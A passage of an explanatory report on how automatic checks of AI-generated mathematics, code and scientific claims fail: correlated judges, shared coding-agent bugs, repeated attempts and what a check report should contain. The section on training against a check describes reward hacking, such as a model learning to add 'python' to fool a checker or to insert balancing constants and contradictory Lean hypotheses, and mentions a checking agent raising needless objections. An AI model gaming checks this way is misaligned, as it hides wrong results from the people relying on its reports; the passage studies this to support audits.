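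More votes can even make a panel slightly worse. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judge's vote with the majority of nine votes raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates, which is the ratio used in Bayes' rule, therefore fell from 1.84 to 1.79. On graduate-level science questions, the extra votes did help, reducing the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

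Programs written separately also share faults. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 people each write the same missile-defence program and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

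Many of these failures had the same cause. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in all three languages.

Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote it. The shared mistake remained, and the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

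Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, while groups written by a single model achieved less than 30%. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

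The encoding is probably the most important thing that checks on a scientific claim share. If one model misreads a claim and then writes the list of dimensions, the Lean statement and the simulation, the misreading can pass all three checks. A second Lean kernel helps only against bugs in the first, because both check the same formal statement. A simulation also adds little if it reuses a wrong equation from the derivation. It is better to have a different person encode the claim for each check, take the equations from a source that the model didn't choose, and include at least one measurement.

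A sound check can also be redundant. If a formula has matched a simulation over a wide range of lengths and values of $g$, its dimensions are almost certainly right, so a dimensional check afterwards adds almost no evidence. It is best to pair a check with one that catches the errors it misses. Dimensional analysis and a few numerical tests work well together when the dimensional check comes first, because it takes almost no effort.

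### Repeated attempts

A low false-acceptance rate gives little protection if a model can keep trying. If a check passes a share $f$ of wrong attempts, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts passes is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a false claim has a probability $f = 0.02$ of passing on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts passes is 64%. An attempt here means a new derivation or encoding, since a deterministic program gives the same answer every time it checks the same file.

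A pass is weaker evidence when the author made repeated attempts. If 5% of claims are true before checking, a pass on a single attempt raises the probability that a claim is true to 71%. If the author made up to 50 attempts and reports only that one passed, the probability is about 8%, because nearly every true claim and 64% of false ones would pass at least once in 50 attempts.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts reread solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic checker had accepted. When a model needed two attempts to get a mix of accepted and rejected solutions, 28% of the accepted solutions were wrong. The share was 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that reviewed accepted solutions judged only 24% and 13% of the last group wrong. Problems that need more attempts are also harder, so the number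 of attempts doesn't explain the whole rise in errors. Whatever the cause, a reader should trust a solution less if it passed on the seventh attempt.

Generating many candidates and submitting one that passes has a similar limit. Let $a$ be the chance that a candidate is right and passes, and $s$ the chance that it passes at all. Iyengar proves that if someone submits a random candidate from those that pass, the chance of success with $N$ candidates is

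$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),$$

which never exceeds $a/s$. For the check in the illustrative table, $a = 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ and $s = 0.2375$, so the limit is 20%. With 50 candidates there is a 92% chance that at least one is right, but the check can't tell which.

### Models trained or prompted to pass a check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward comes from a check, training amounts to a very large number of attempts to pass it. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of this kind of training in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that how often a checker errs matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger its errors.

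In one experiment, the rewards were wrong for 40% of the questions, yet the model reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were right. In another, a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training. When including "python" worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to do it.

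The checks in this field have similar weaknesses. A model rewarded for consistent dimensions could learn to insert a constant with whatever dimension balances the equation. If it also writes its own Lean statements, it could learn to include hypotheses that contradict each other. These are inferences from how the checks work, not results of training experiments. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five sets of Lean problems that found empty statements, which inflate scores, and unprovable ones, which lower them.

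Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that the reward can rise while correctness falls, and that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts, so someone has to audit correctness separately. Even a small audit is useful. If 10% of accepted claims were wrong, a random sample of 30 would include at least one wrong claim about 96% of the time.

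A model that revises its work after each error message is under the same pressure on a smaller scale. One precaution is to keep a final check whose results the model never sees. Another is to fix the claim and its assumptions in advance, as with Lean's comparator.

Error rates also need to be measured again when the model changes. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems that had a weak set of tests and a stricter set for reference. The share of faulty programs that passed the weak tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o and rose with the model's ability, probably because better models make subtler mistakes. Both models are old, but the trend suggests that a false-acceptance rate measured on last year's model is too low for this year's.

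### What a report of checks should contain

"Verified" alone tells a reader very little. The example below is a made-up report for the pendulum formula with its first correction.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Encoded claim | For releases from up to 1 radian, $T = 2\pi\sqrt{\ell/g}\,(1+\theta_0^2/16)$ to within 0.5% |
| Authors of the encoding | A physicist wrote the list of dimensions and the equation of motion; the model that derived the formula wrote the simulation |
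| Dimensions | Pass, in SI units; the check doesn't test the factor 1/16 |
| Simulation | Pass at 0.5 and 1 radian, with the exact equation for a pendulum without friction |
| Lean | No verdict: the proof of the 0.5% bound is unfinished |
| Attempts | Four formulas; three failed the simulation, and the model received the results each time |
| Not tested | Air resistance, stretching of the string |

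The encoded claim should appear in full, with a link to the file, because every result applies only to that version. Readers can use the encoders' names to judge whether the checks could share a misreading of the claim. The scope of each check includes its tolerance, the cases it ran and its assumptions.

The report should also list items without a verdict, as Yu's DualityCert certificates do. Otherwise a reader may mistake an unfinished proof for a pass. It should include the number of attempts, counting failures, and whether the model received feedback from the check that finally accepted its work. For training, Gupta and Joshi recommend also reporting the checker's exact version and settings, and its rates of false acceptance and false rejection on the model's own answers at both the start and end of training.

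### Checking costs and reading time

Automatic checks are useful mainly because expert reading is slow. Suppose an expert needs four hours to read a claim properly and can then tell whether it is true. With the shares of true claims in the illustrative table, finding one true claim takes an average of 80 hours of reading with no checks, 20 hours after one check and about 7 hours after two independent checks.

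With the same numbers, the second check runs on 2,375 claims and removes 1,544, which saves the expert about 2.6 hours per claim checked. It is worth running if encoding a claim and dealing with the result takes less expert time than that. If its errors have the correlation that Kohli measured, the saving falls to about 1.6 hours. The second check also rejects 24 true claims, which may matter more than the hours saved if true claims are rare and valuable.

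A dimensional check takes almost no work once the list of dimensions exists, so it should nearly always come first. Zi and colleagues similarly save computation by running their symbolic verifier before the neural network, which needs much more of it. The cost of formalization is harder to estimate. Using the model for *FormalScience* was cheap, but an expert still had to review the statements.

False alarms also take up expert time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, describes a checking agent that objected to harmless differences in convention and asked for unnecessary generality. A person had to separate these objections from real errors. Such a checker may still be worth using, but any estimate of its value should include the time spent on its false alarms.

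The balance also changes as claims become easier to produce. *NOVA* (2026) models discovery by AI mathematically and finds that checking limits the pace of discovery when it takes far more resources than generating. If the false-acceptance rate stays fixed, wrong results can then accumulate among the accepted ones faster than new correct ones. A laboratory in that position gains more from a stricter check, or from fewer and better claims, than from a faster generator.

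Checks can also shorten the reading. An expert who has a sound Lean proof of the derivation doesn't need to redo the algebra and can spend the four hours on the premises, the definitions and the choice of formula.
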